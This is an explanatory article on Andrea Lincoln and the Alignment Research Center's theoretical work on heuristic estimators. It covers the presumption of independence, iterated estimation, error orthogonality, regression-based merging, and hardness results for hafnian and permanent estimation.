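# Andrea Lincoln and the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic estimators

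## Andrea Lincoln, ARC and the idea of a heuristic estimator

Andrea Lincoln is a theoretical computer scientist at Boston University who studies computational complexity, including how much time any algorithm must take to solve a given problem. She and four co-authors wrote *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, a 2024 paper produced with researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The paper is about heuristic estimators, algorithms that estimate a mathematical quantity from arguments that may fall short of proof. Its central question is what it would mean for such an algorithm to be unable to predict its own errors. The paper lists its authors alphabetically and doesn't attribute any part to a particular author, so its results belong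 to all five. The idea of a heuristic estimator comes from a 2022 ARC paper that Lincoln did not co-write.

### Lincoln's research and her view of alignment

Lincoln took her doctorate at MIT in 2020 under Virginia Vassilevska Williams, held a postdoctoral fellowship with Barna Saha at UC Berkeley in 2020–2021 and joined the Boston University faculty in 2023, according to her profile there. Her thesis, *Applications of fine-grained complexity*, is in the field where she has published most. Much of complexity theory is about whether a problem has an algorithm whose running time grows as some fixed power of the input size. Researchers in fine-grained complexity study how small that power can be, for example whether a problem whose best known algorithm takes n³ steps could be solved in n^2.9. Their answers usually depend on a few well-studied conjectures, and they reach them through reductions,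 which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. On her website, Lincoln describes her aim as building networks of reductions that give shared explanations for why problems are hard. The 2024 paper likewise uses a reduction to show that a natural method of combining estimates is intractable.

She has also done some hands-on work with neural networks. According to her site, she contributed to the Residual Stream Viewer, an online tool for inspecting GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The residual stream is the model's intermediate state, a list of 768 numbers for each word or word fragment at each layer. The viewer colours each word or fragment by how closely its list aligns with a direction the user chooses, which helps the user guess what that direction represents.

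In a short statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Lincoln* page, Lincoln calls alignment a fundamental problem and says she believes human flourishing requires a solution. She thinks provable guarantees suit circumstances where the solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". A safeguard faces such pressure when a training process or a capable AI system searches hard for whatever scores well. That search tends to find rare gaps that ordinary testing misses, and a proof would rule those gaps out.

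In the same statement she supports efforts by the UK government's AI Security Institute to produce alignment methods with guarantees of this sort. According to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), she sits on the advisory board of the institute's Alignment Project, an international research fund, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter and Shafi Goldwasser. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes only three of the project's first 60 grants, none of them hers, so it doesn't show whether the fund also pays for her own research. One of the three went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, so a seat on the board evidently does not rule out a grant.

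The 2024 paper with ARC departs from the provable approach that Lincoln endorses. In *Research update*, a summary of the paper, ARC's researchers write that they believe formal proofs of tight bounds on the interesting behaviour of large neural networks are out of reach. They study heuristic arguments because these do not require certainty. One can hold both positions, wanting guarantees where they are attainable and good estimates elsewhere.

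Neither Lincoln's site nor the Alignment Research Center's staff page describes a role for her at ARC. The paper lists Boston University as her only affiliation, and ARC dates most of the work to 2023, the year she arrived at the university.

### What ARC is trying to do

Anyone can measure how often a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems, but nobody can derive that success rate by analysing how the model works. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026), who had just returned as ARC's executive director, argues that this ignorance is at the root of the alignment problem, because developers who do not know why a network performs well cannot tell which changes in circumstances will make it fail. He wants to find mechanistic explanations, which account for a network's behaviour starting from its internal computation. ARC would use them to predict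 how the network will behave in new conditions, and then use the predictions to train it better.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have explained the surprises in their own fields in essentially every case. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. Overall, he gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

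No person could read a full explanation of a network with trillions of parameters, so a computer would have to check and use it. The 2022 paper describes what form such an explanation might take. The paper begins with number theory.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians often have good reason to expect an answer that they cannot prove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, trace much of this reasoning to one rule for estimating the expected value of a product XY. When someone has estimates for X and Y but does not know how the two are related, the rule is to assume that E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] until an argument shows a relation. For events, this means multiplying their probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. The mathematician Terence Tao had set out essentially the same principle in 2012, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu do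 not claim it is new. Their paper is about how to turn it into a precise procedure.

The first example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of that number plus 2. Calculating how often both are prime is extraordinarily difficult, so one presumes that the two events are independent and multiplies their probabilities. This gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that both are prime, and an expected number of pairs below N of about N/(ln N)², which grows without limit as N grows. If one also treats different pairs as independent of each other, the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many such pairs, has probability 1.

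Further arguments change the estimate. Every prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. This doubles the estimate. Considering divisibility by 3 then lowers it. A prime x above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, about equally often, and if the remainder is 1, x + 2 is a multiple of 3. So x + 2 avoids being a multiple of 3 half the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for a random number, which reduces the estimate by a quarter. Divisibility by 5, 7, 11 and so on reduces it further, by smaller and smaller amounts. Together, the known corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, and the corrected formula appears to agree with experimental data.

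A later argument can also completely overturn an estimate. Applied to pairs x and x + 1, the original reasoning again gives N/(ln N)² pairs of primes and again gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted only for chance in how the primes are distributed, not for the possibility that someone would notice a connection between the two numbers. Christiano and his co-authors say explicitly that their probabilities never account for that possibility.

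The rule also applies to computer programs. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that outputs 256 bits. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs, far too many to test whether any makes it output all zeros, but one can estimate the chance that such an input exists. If one treats the inputs to each step of the calculation as independent, every output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If one also presumes that the output bits are independent of one another, a given input yields all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, and the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs does so is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. This estimate uses no sampling, and every step except the presumption of independence is ordinary deduction.

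It is hard to measure how widely such reasoning applies. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues estimated that they could find an argument of this type that convinced them for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because they judged their own arguments by eye. Without a formal standard, they could not tell how easily someone could argue for something false in the same style.

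### From proof verifier to heuristic estimator

For formal proofs, the standard is a proof verifier, an efficient program that takes a statement and a purported proof in a fixed language and checks whether the proof is valid. Christiano and colleagues want a similar standard for looser reasoning. A heuristic argument, written π, is a formal piece of reasoning or partial computation that bears on a quantity but need not prove its value. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical efficient algorithm that takes a formally specified quantity Y and a set Π of heuristic arguments, and returns a best guess at Y. The 2022 paper writes this guess as an expectation sign with a tilde. ARC later switched to G(Y | Π), the estimate of Y given Π, to distinguish it from a true expected value.

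Someone must supply the proof that the verifier checks and the arguments that the estimator turns into a number. How to find good arguments is a separate question, which ARC considers one of the hardest its approach faces.

Without a valid proof or disproof, a verifier returns no verdict on a statement, but an estimator returns a number even when Π, its set of heuristic arguments, is empty. A proof settles a question permanently, whereas a new heuristic argument can undermine an earlier one, so the estimator has to accept a set of arguments and combine what they imply.

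ARC's summary of the 2024 paper gives a simple illustration. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the twenty numbers from 101 to 120. Before any root is computed, the sensible guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so G should return 90. If G is then given an argument π₁₀₁, a computation showing that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, its estimate should move to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second computation shows that the digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. With all twenty computations in Π, the estimate should equal Y.

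### What a good estimator must satisfy

A program that returned arbitrary numbers would also fit the definition, so the 2022 paper adds conditions. These are the ones on which later work leans:

- Correct constants: G(c | Π) = c for every constant c.
- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π) for all quantities X and Y and constants a and b.
- Respect for proofs: given a proof that X ≥ 0, one can turn it into a heuristic argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 for every set Π that contains π.

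A linear estimator that respects proofs also respects proofs of equality. A proof that X = Y yields proofs that X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0. When Π contains the matching arguments, the estimate of X − Y can be neither negative nor positive, so it is zero. By linearity, X and Y then get the same estimate.

Linearity also rules out some estimators that look reasonable at first. One such estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the tightest ones. Suppose A and B each equal 0 or 1, but are defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule then gives 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the four products always sum to 1. Presuming that A and B are independent coin flips gives 1/4 for each product and the correct total.

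The paper proposes three further requirements. Repeating or reordering the arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should adding an irrelevant one. When no argument in Π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY should be the product of their separate estimates. This last requirement is the presumption of independence, and the paper can state it only informally because "a reason to think that they are related" still needs a definition.

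Christiano and colleagues deliberately do not require that every new argument improve the estimate. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with a starting estimate of 0 for their sum. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. This complicates any use in AI safety, where the search for arguments might itself be under optimization pressure.

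Small examples show how hard the conditions are to meet. A boolean circuit is a network of simple logical operations, or gates, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs 1 on random inputs. For one circuit with three input bits, presuming independence at every gate gives an estimate of 30/64, about 47%. The true figure is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input and are highly correlated. An estimator can do better by tracking the correlations described in its arguments. Christiano and colleagues built an estimator that does this, but it often returned "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

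They also needed a way to tell whether a bad argument had distorted an estimator's output. Their test uses cases such as twin primes, where any large change to the accepted estimate would astonish experts. For each case, there should be some formal version of the accepted argument that keeps the estimate near the accepted value, no matter what misleading arguments an adversary adds to Π. An estimator could pass by storing a list of answers, so they propose judging estimators on examples their designers haven't seen.

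Earlier methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including logical induction, mostly learn from track records. Such a system would come to rely on heuristic arguments after they had predicted well, but it would not revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because it was given the heuristic argument for it.

The 2022 paper left open whether any efficient estimator can capture intuitively valid arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. It reports no estimator that meets all six of its conditions. Of those conditions, linearity and respect for proofs have held up best since then, but ARC researchers report that the two are not enough, since some estimators satisfy both and still behave unreasonably.

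## How to require that an estimator cannot predict its own errors

### An estimator that meets two conditions and still misbehaves

In chapter 9 of the doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman, a co-author of the 2022 paper, described an efficient estimator for boolean circuits that satisfies both linearity and respect for proofs. It estimates p(C), the share of possible inputs on which a circuit C outputs 1. Linearity here means that the estimate for C must be the average of the estimates for the two smaller circuits made by fixing one input bit of C at 0 or at 1.

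The estimator first searches its arguments for valid proofs of linear facts, such as p(C₁) + p(C₂) ≤ 1, and records each proven fact as a constraint. It adds the constraints that must hold between a circuit and the smaller circuits made by fixing some of its bits. Then it uses linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find numbers that satisfy every constraint. From these numbers it builds a simple model of what the circuit outputs on each input, and it returns the model's average output.

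Usually many sets of numbers satisfy the constraints, and the solver returns whichever it happens to reach. Neyman therefore calls the estimates "in some sense arbitrary". A natural fix is to take the centre of the region that contains all the solutions, but irrelevant constraints can move that centre. For three circuits about which nothing is known, the centre gives a sensible estimate of 1/2 each. Let C be a fourth circuit that outputs 1 exactly when the other three all do. Then p(C) cannot exceed any of their probabilities, and it cannot be less than the sum of their probabilities minus 2. These bounds hold for any three circuits, so they give no information about C₁ in particular, yet adding them moves the estimate of p(C₁) from 1/2 to 14/25. This happens because the bounds allow a wider range of values for p(C) when the three probabilities are fairly high than when they are low, which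 pulls the centre of the region upwards.

In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues required that irrelevant arguments not change an estimate, but only informally, and Neyman found it hard to define irrelevance. Another possible fix is to require every estimate of p(C) to lie between 0 and 1. Neyman proved that no efficient estimator can do this while also satisfying linearity and respect for proofs, unless P = PP. If P = PP, efficient algorithms could count the solutions of any logical formula, which complexity theorists think very unlikely.

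The proof uses formulas made of k clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". A circuit takes such a formula and a true-or-false value for each variable, and outputs 1 if the values satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise. Random values satisfy each clause of a random formula with probability 7/8, so it is easy to prove that the circuit's average output is (7/8)ᵏ. It is just as easy to prove that the output is 0 whenever a given clause fails.

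Suppose the estimator receives all these proofs. Its estimates for the inputs that break a given clause must average 0, and since none may be negative, each must be 0. On the remaining inputs, the true output is 1 and no estimate may exceed 1. The overall average must be (7/8)ᵏ, so each of those estimates must equal 1. The estimator is then right on every input. Its estimate for any formula gives the exact share of values that satisfy it, so an efficient estimator would count solutions efficiently.

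An efficient estimator that is linear and respects proofs will therefore almost certainly return some impossible probabilities. Neyman looked for further conditions in the rules for expected values.

### The principle of unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), which Lincoln co-wrote, developed that idea. It starts from an informal requirement, called the principle of unpredictable errors, that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

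The requirement is modeled on a Bayesian reasoner, who assigns probabilities to the possibilities and revises them as evidence arrives. If the reasoner expects tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate of some quantity, they already have a reason to raise it today. Their best guess at their future estimate must therefore equal their present estimate, even if they are certain the estimate will change. Probability theorists call this the martingale property.

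In the square-root example, the estimate of Y, the sum of the twenty digits, is 90 when the estimator has no arguments. Adding the computation π₁₀₁ will move the estimate to one of ten values between 85.5 and 94.5, which average 90. The first two computations move it to 90.5 and then back to 90, and after all twenty it is 78, the true value. The starting estimate was 12 too high, but the estimator could not have predicted the direction of this error from the information it had at the start.

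The same holds for a computation that stops early. Suppose it shows only that √101 lies between 10.049875 and 10.049879, so the sixth digit must be 5, 6, 7 or 8. The estimate for that digit becomes 6.5 and the estimate of Y becomes 92. Finishing the computation would change the estimate of Y to 90.5, 91.5, 92.5 or 93.5, which average 92.

None of these digits is random. Y is fixed at 78, and the averages are over what a reasoner has not yet worked out. The theorems showing that a Bayesian cannot predict their own errors are about random quantities, so they do not automatically apply to G, and the authors had to turn them into requirements.

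### Iterated estimation

The most direct requirement applies the estimator to its own output. Because G is a program, G(Y | Π) is itself a mathematical expression with a definite value, and G can estimate it like any other. An estimator satisfies iterated estimation if, for every quantity Y and every set of arguments Π′ contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In words, when G uses fewer arguments to estimate what it would return given more, the result equals its present estimate. For example, let Π′ contain only π₁₀₁ and let Π contain π₁₀₁ and π₁₀₂. The right-hand side is 90.5, so the left-hand side must also be 90.5, even though the inner expression G(Y | Π) actually equals 90.

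The equation copies the law of iterated expectations, a theorem of probability theory:

E[E[Y | H] | H′] = E[Y | H′].

Here H stands for some information and H′ for part of it. Someone who has only H′ doesn't know what they would expect Y to be if they learned the rest of H, but the average over all the possibilities equals what they expect now.

In the version for G, the argument π₁₀₂ is written out inside the expression that the outer G has to estimate, so a program that used it there could work out that the answer is 90. Christiano and colleagues do not want G to do this, because combining arguments is difficult and they want G to combine only those it receives as arguments. Neyman's thesis contains an earlier informal version of the property, in which Neyman describes the outer G as "blinded" to the extra arguments and concedes that this is a reason for scepticism. Neyman's defence is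 that nobody expects G to discover facts about a program unless an argument points them out, and here the program is G itself.

### Error orthogonality

An error can be zero on average and still follow a pattern. A forecaster's temperatures might be right on average but too high on the days forecast to be hot and too low on the days forecast to be cold. Anyone who noticed could improve the forecasts by moving each one towards the average. Conditional expectations never have this fault, because of a stronger theorem that the authors call the projection law:

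E[(Y − E[Y | H]) · E[X | H] | H′] = 0.

Y − E[Y | H] is the error left after using all of H to estimate Y. E[X | H] is the estimate of another quantity X from the same information. The product of the two averages to zero because anything in H that could help predict the error has already gone into the estimate of Y. The name comes from geometry, where E[Y | H] is the projection of Y onto the set of quantities that H determines, and the error is perpendicular, or orthogonal, to that set.

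The corresponding requirement on G is error orthogonality. For all quantities X and Y, and all sets Π₁ and Π₂ contained in Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

G uses Π to produce the estimate of Y whose error is being estimated, and Π₁ to produce the estimate of X. The outer G is given Π₂. If the equation failed, then by G's own estimate, adding some multiple of G(X | Π₁) to G(Y | Π) would give a better estimate of Y.

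For example, let X be the sixth digit of √101, and suppose π₁₀₁ is in both Π and Π₁, while Π₂ is empty. The outer G is then not given the digit, but the inner estimate of Y already includes it, whatever its value. The remaining error comes from the other nineteen digits, which have no apparent connection to this one, so the outer estimate of the product is 0.

The condition that Π contain Π₁ and Π₂ is essential. Suppose that Π and Π₁ are empty and that Π₂ contains π₁₀₁. The inner estimates are 90 for Y and 4.5 for X, while the outer G, which has the digit available, estimates Y as 90.5. The expression equals (90.5 − 90) × 4.5 = 2.25. An estimator with more information ought to detect errors in an estimate made with less, so this result is not a defect in G.

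When Π and Π₂ are empty and Π₁ contains π₁₀₁, the estimate of Y is still 90, but G(X | Π₁) is now the digit itself. A high digit makes Y more likely to exceed 90, so the outer estimate should be positive. If all ten digits are equally likely, it is 8.25, the variance of the digit. This correlation is also legitimate, because the estimate of Y did not use the argument about X.

Error orthogonality includes iterated estimation as the special case X = 1 only under a further assumption. The outer G receives the expression G(1 | Π₁) rather than the number 1, and no condition so far requires G to treat the two alike. Similarly, the requirement of correct constants makes G return 2 for the constant 2, but not necessarily 4 for the expression 2 · 2.

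### Why nested estimates give little guidance

An estimator might satisfy iterated estimation through a special rule. Whenever its input has the form G(Y | Π) and its own arguments Π′ are among those in Π, it could compute G(Y | Π′) and return the result. The equation would then hold whether or not G behaves sensibly on other inputs. The authors want the property to follow from the way G handles expressions in general.

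They compare this with a proof verifier that has to check the statement "if the verifier accepts π as a proof of x, then x is true". A proof of this always exists, because either π proves x or a record of the verifier's run shows that it rejected π. A good verifier would check that proof step by step like any other, without a special rule for statements of this form.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the trick still works when G must also satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. If it does, someone could patch an unreasonable estimator, such as the one based on linear programming, to meet the new requirements without improving its other estimates.

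The nested equations are also hard to use when designing an estimator. Linearity is useful because it constrains simple cases. Once G has estimated A and B, its estimate for A + B follows. But even the simplest consequence of iterated estimation involves an expression that contains all of G's code, so it gives little guidance to a designer who has not yet written that code.

### Accuracy over a distribution

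The authors therefore tried replacing the outer G with an ordinary average. Choose a probability distribution over problems Y. Let f(Y) be an estimator, and let X be a predictor, meaning some other number that one can calculate from the problem. Then f is X-accurate if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where the average is over the chosen distribution. An estimator is multiaccurate for a set of predictors if it is X-accurate for every X in the set, and self-accurate if the equation holds with f itself in the place of X. The word "multiaccuracy" comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it describes a predictor that looks unbiased to each of a set of statistical tests. With X = 1 the condition says that the average error is zero, which makes it the counterpart of iterated estimation. Self-accuracy is the counterpart of error orthogonality.

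Suppose each problem has the form Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The estimator f = 3b leaves out the 2a term, so its error is 2a. This error averages zero, so f is 1-accurate. Since a and b are independent, 2a · 3b also averages zero, so f is self-accurate. But 2a · a averages 2, so f is not a-accurate, and adding 2a to f would eliminate the error.

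By contrast, the estimator 6b has the right mean but is not self-accurate. Its error is 2a − 3b, and the product of that error with 6b averages −18. This average is negative because the estimates are too extreme, and halving them would make them more accurate.

A short calculation shows why accuracy rules out improvements of this kind. If one adds c times X to f, the mean squared error becomes

E[(Y − f − cX)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2c · E[(Y − f)X] + c² · E[X²].

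The expected squared error of f + cX is a parabola in c, with its minimum at c = E[(Y − f)X] / E[X²]. If f is X-accurate, the numerator is zero, so the best choice is c = 0 and adding a multiple of X cannot improve f. Otherwise, some multiple will. For f = 3b and X = a, the formula gives c = 2/1 = 2, which adds the missing 2a. The Alignment Research Center's summary describes X-accuracy as having "the right amount of X". Similarly, if f is accurate for each of several predictors, adding a weighted sum of them cannot improve it.

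On their own, 1-accuracy and self-accuracy are weak requirements. In this example, even the estimator that always returns 0 satisfies both. Multiaccuracy is more demanding when the list of predictors is rich, because the estimator has to make good use of all of them. Iterated estimation and error orthogonality mainly require G's answers to be consistent with one another, whereas accuracy can also require G to use particular information.

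The drawback here is that someone has to choose the distribution, which the nested properties don't require. If a and b had a correlation of 0.5, the product 2a · 3b would average 3, and 3b would no longer be self-accurate.

### Merging estimates by regression

To apply the definition to a heuristic estimator, one replaces f(Y) with G(Y | Π). Because the average is over many problems, an argument is now a program that G runs on whichever problem it receives, rather than a computation about one fixed Y. G is X-accurate if some short argument makes its estimates X-accurate and they remain so no matter which arguments are added. The argument has to be short because a long enough one could compute Y. Self-accuracy requires the error of G's estimate from a set of arguments to be uncorrelated, in the sense of the equation above, with G's estimate from any smaller subset of them.

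G must remain accurate as it receives more arguments, and this requirement determines how it should merge estimates. If one argument makes G accurate for X₁ and another makes it accurate for X₂, then G must be accurate for both X₁ and X₂ when it receives both arguments. Least-squares regression achieves this by taking the weighted sum of the available estimates that has the smallest mean squared error. Adding a multiple of X₁ or X₂ cannot improve that sum, because its weights are already the best ones, so the sum is accurate for both. It is also self-accurate, because it is a weighted sum of X₁ and X₂.

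If Y = a + b + c, where a, b and c are independent standard normals, one argument might yield the estimate X₁ = a + b and another X₂ = b + c. Adding the estimates would count b twice. Regression instead gives a merged estimate w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, with weights calculated from the average products of X₁, X₂ and Y. The averages of X₁² and X₂² are both 2, the average of X₁X₂ is 1 because the two estimates share b, and the averages of X₁Y and X₂Y are both 2. The weights must satisfy 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, so both are 2/3. The merged estimate has a mean squared error of 1/3, compared with 1 for either estimate alone and 1 for their plain sum.

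*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* applies the method to logical formulas like those in the proof about probabilities between 0 and 1. The task is to estimate what share of the possible true/false assignments to its variables satisfies a given formula. With five clauses, the average over all formulas is (7/8)⁵, or about 51%. Each variable gives a better estimate, which is the average over only the formulas that match the given one in where that variable must be true and where it must be false. These requirements are independent from one variable to the next, so the estimates' differences from 51% are uncorrelated and regression gives each difference a weight of 1. The merged estimate is 51% plus the sum of the differences.

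On ten thousand random formulas with ten variables and five clauses, this estimate explained 78% of the variation in the true shares. It can return values below 0 or above 1, as can Neyman's linear-programming estimator, which returns the same number when given proofs of the same averages.

The weights are easy to find here because the variables' contributions do not overlap. In general, regression requires the average product of every pair of estimates, and computing even one of these averages can be intractable.

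## Two test problems and what complexity theory shows about them

Christiano and colleagues tested accuracy on two estimation problems that are easy to state but have no known efficient algorithm for computing the exact answer. In the first, regression is a sensible way to merge two estimates, but finding its weights is intractable. In the second, the weights are easy to find, but the merged estimate can be negative even though the true value cannot.

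### The expected product of correlated variables

The first problem is to find the average of the product of n random variables, Z₁ to Zₙ, given the covariance Σᵢⱼ of each pair. The variables all average zero, so Σᵢⱼ is the average of ZᵢZⱼ. They are also jointly normal, which means that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. Christiano and colleagues chose this problem because it isolates the hard part of a more general one, estimating the average output of a calculation made of additions and multiplications. By linearity, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but there is no comparable rule for products.

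An exact formula has existed since 1918. One splits the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of those pairs, and adds up the results over every possible way of pairing. Four variables have three pairings:

E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

Mathematicians call this sum the hafnian of the covariance matrix. It has 15 terms for six variables, 945 for ten and more than 10²³ for forty.

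A natural estimate adds up only some of the terms, and this partial sum can cover many pairings while still being quick to compute. For example, suppose forty variables are divided into ten blocks of four, and variables are paired only within their block. Each block contributes a sum of three terms, and multiplying the ten sums together covers 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pairings in 59 additions and multiplications. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of construction a pairing structure. It starts from single pairs and uses two operations. A product combines pairings of separate groups of variables, and a union joins two non-overlapping lists of pairings of the same group.

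Accuracy also requires a distribution over problems. Here each covariance is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The terms for two different pairings are then uncorrelated, because their product contains some covariance only once, and that covariance averages zero. The square of each term averages 1. The average product of two partial sums is therefore the number of pairings they share.

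With four variables, call the three terms a, b and c, and suppose that the two estimates are X₁ = a + b and X₂ = b + c. Each contains two terms and they share one, so the averages match those in the earlier regression example and both weights are again 2/3. The merged estimate is (2a + 4b + 2c)/3, which leaves an error of (a − b + c)/3. This error averages (1 − 1)/3 = 0 when multiplied by a + b and (−1 + 1)/3 = 0 when multiplied by b + c, so the merged estimate is accurate for both X₁ and X₂.

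The pairing that the two estimates share is easy to see in this example, but longer recipes require counting the pairings common to two lists that may be far too long to write out.

### Why counting shared pairings is hard

Theorem 4.9 of the paper shows that this counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, because the count shows whether there are any. Complexity theorists believe no efficient algorithm can solve a #P-hard problem.

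The proof is a reduction that turns any formula made of three-part clauses, the kind Neyman used in the proof about impossible probabilities, into two pairing structures. The number of pairings these structures share equals the number of solutions to the formula.

Each clause has three slots, one for each variable it mentions, and each slot gets its own four items, A, B, C and D. Pairing A with C and B with D means the slot's variable is false, while pairing A with D and B with C means it is true. A formula with k clauses needs 12k items.

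The first structure encodes truth assignments. For each variable, it allows marking that variable's slots either all false or all true. With m variables, this gives 2ᵐ pairings, one for each truth assignment.

The second structure encodes the clauses. The three slots of a clause have eight possible settings, and seven of them satisfy the clause. The structure takes the union of those seven, then the product over all k clauses, which gives 7ᵏ pairings. Many of these are inconsistent, because a variable can be true in one clause and false in another.

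A pairing in both structures gives each variable a single value and satisfies every clause, so it is a solution of the formula. Conversely, every solution appears in both structures. For example, the formula with clauses "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "(not x₁) or x₂ or x₃" has 8 pairings in its first structure and 49 in its second. The two structures share 6 pairings, one for each assignment in which x₂ or x₃ is true.

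Both recipes are short even when the lists are extremely long, so an efficient way to compute the average product of two partial sums would let us count the solutions of any such formula. Computing the regression weights is no easier, because we can easily calculate the size of each list from its recipe, then use the sizes and weights to solve for the number of shared pairings.

The theorem covers only merges that are weighted sums. Regression gives the only weighted sum that is accurate for both estimates, but a more complicated formula might also be accurate and be easier to compute. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find such a formula for every pair of structures. They also conjecture that no efficient heuristic estimator can be self-accurate and accurate for all pairing structures. This is a stronger claim because a heuristic argument could include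 advice about how to merge its estimate with others. They doubt that advice would help, since an estimator would seem to need it for every pair of estimates.

### Approximate merging

Exact accuracy may be too strict a requirement. The authors call an estimator approximately accurate for X if the best correction from adding a multiple of X is small compared with the estimator itself. Approximate weights can be enough for this, and one can get them from an approximate count of the shared pairings.

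To get that count, the authors' algorithm draws random pairings from one structure and checks what fraction of them the other also contains. It then uses the results in an ordinary regression. Drawing random covariances and averaging the product of the two estimates would work poorly because the products vary too much. With forty variables, the square of even a single term averages 1 but has a variance of about 3.5 billion.

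The number of samples grows as 1/σ⁴, where σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of correlations between the estimates. σ is close to zero when some of the estimates are nearly redundant. For two estimates with a positive correlation ρ, σ is 1 − ρ, so in the four-variable example σ is 1/2 and 1/σ⁴ is 16. But if two structures each contain 59,049 pairings and share all but one, σ is 1/59,049 and 1/σ⁴ is about 10¹⁹.

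Two estimates that similar are almost interchangeable. The authors believe that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, would give approximate accuracy for each estimate in polynomial time, however small σ is. They don't expect the result always to be self-accurate, because with many estimates the best weights can be exponentially large, and small errors on the separate estimates can then become a large error on their weighted sum. Self-accuracy is still worth requiring. Without it, an estimator consisting mostly of noise could pass the test, because the definition allows a larger error when the estimator itself is larger, and noise makes it larger. The authors know of no efficient method that works for all pairing structures, though they have not ruled one out.

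### The permanent of a matrix

The second problem is to estimate the permanent of an n × n matrix. Each way of choosing n entries, with exactly one in each row and column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) has two such choices, so its permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10. Computing the permanent exactly is #P-hard even for matrices of 0s and 1s, although the determinant, which differs only in subtracting some of the products, is easy to compute. The permanent is a special case of the hafnian in which every pair joins a row to a column.

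Presuming independence in different ways gives three quick estimates, each of which is n! times the average product of n randomly chosen entries.

- The row estimate picks one entry from each row and ignores the rule that the columns must differ. For the example it is 2 × 1.5 × 3.5 = 10.5.
- The column estimate picks one entry from each column and ignores the rule about rows. It is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.
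- The matrix-sum estimate picks entries from anywhere in the matrix, possibly the same one twice. It is 2 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 12.5.

Christiano and colleagues worked out the regression weights for these estimates over matrices with independent standard normal entries. For 2 × 2 matrices, their formula reduces to row + column − matrix sum + 0.5. The matrix sum gets a negative weight because the row and column estimates both reflect the overall size of the entries, so adding them counts it twice. In the example, the merged estimate is 10.5, which is reasonable.

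For the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), however, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the matrix-sum estimate is 2, so the merged estimate is −1.5. The permanent of a matrix without negative entries is a sum of non-negative products, so it cannot be negative. The Alignment Research Center writes in its summary that an estimate may be unreasonable at first, but it should be possible to correct it once someone points out the problem. The researchers found no natural way to do this while keeping the estimator accurate. The estimator could return a fixed number for every non-negative matrix and use regression for the others, but it would then ignore all three estimates in the cases where they are most sensible.

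A natural merge for non-negative matrices is row × column ÷ matrix sum. It multiplies the matrix-sum estimate by row ÷ matrix sum, to account for the rule that the entries must come from different rows, and then makes the matching correction for columns. In the first example the result is 10.5 × 12 ÷ 12.5 = 10.08, closer to the true value of 10 than any of the three estimates or their regression merge. In the second example the result is 0, which is the true value.

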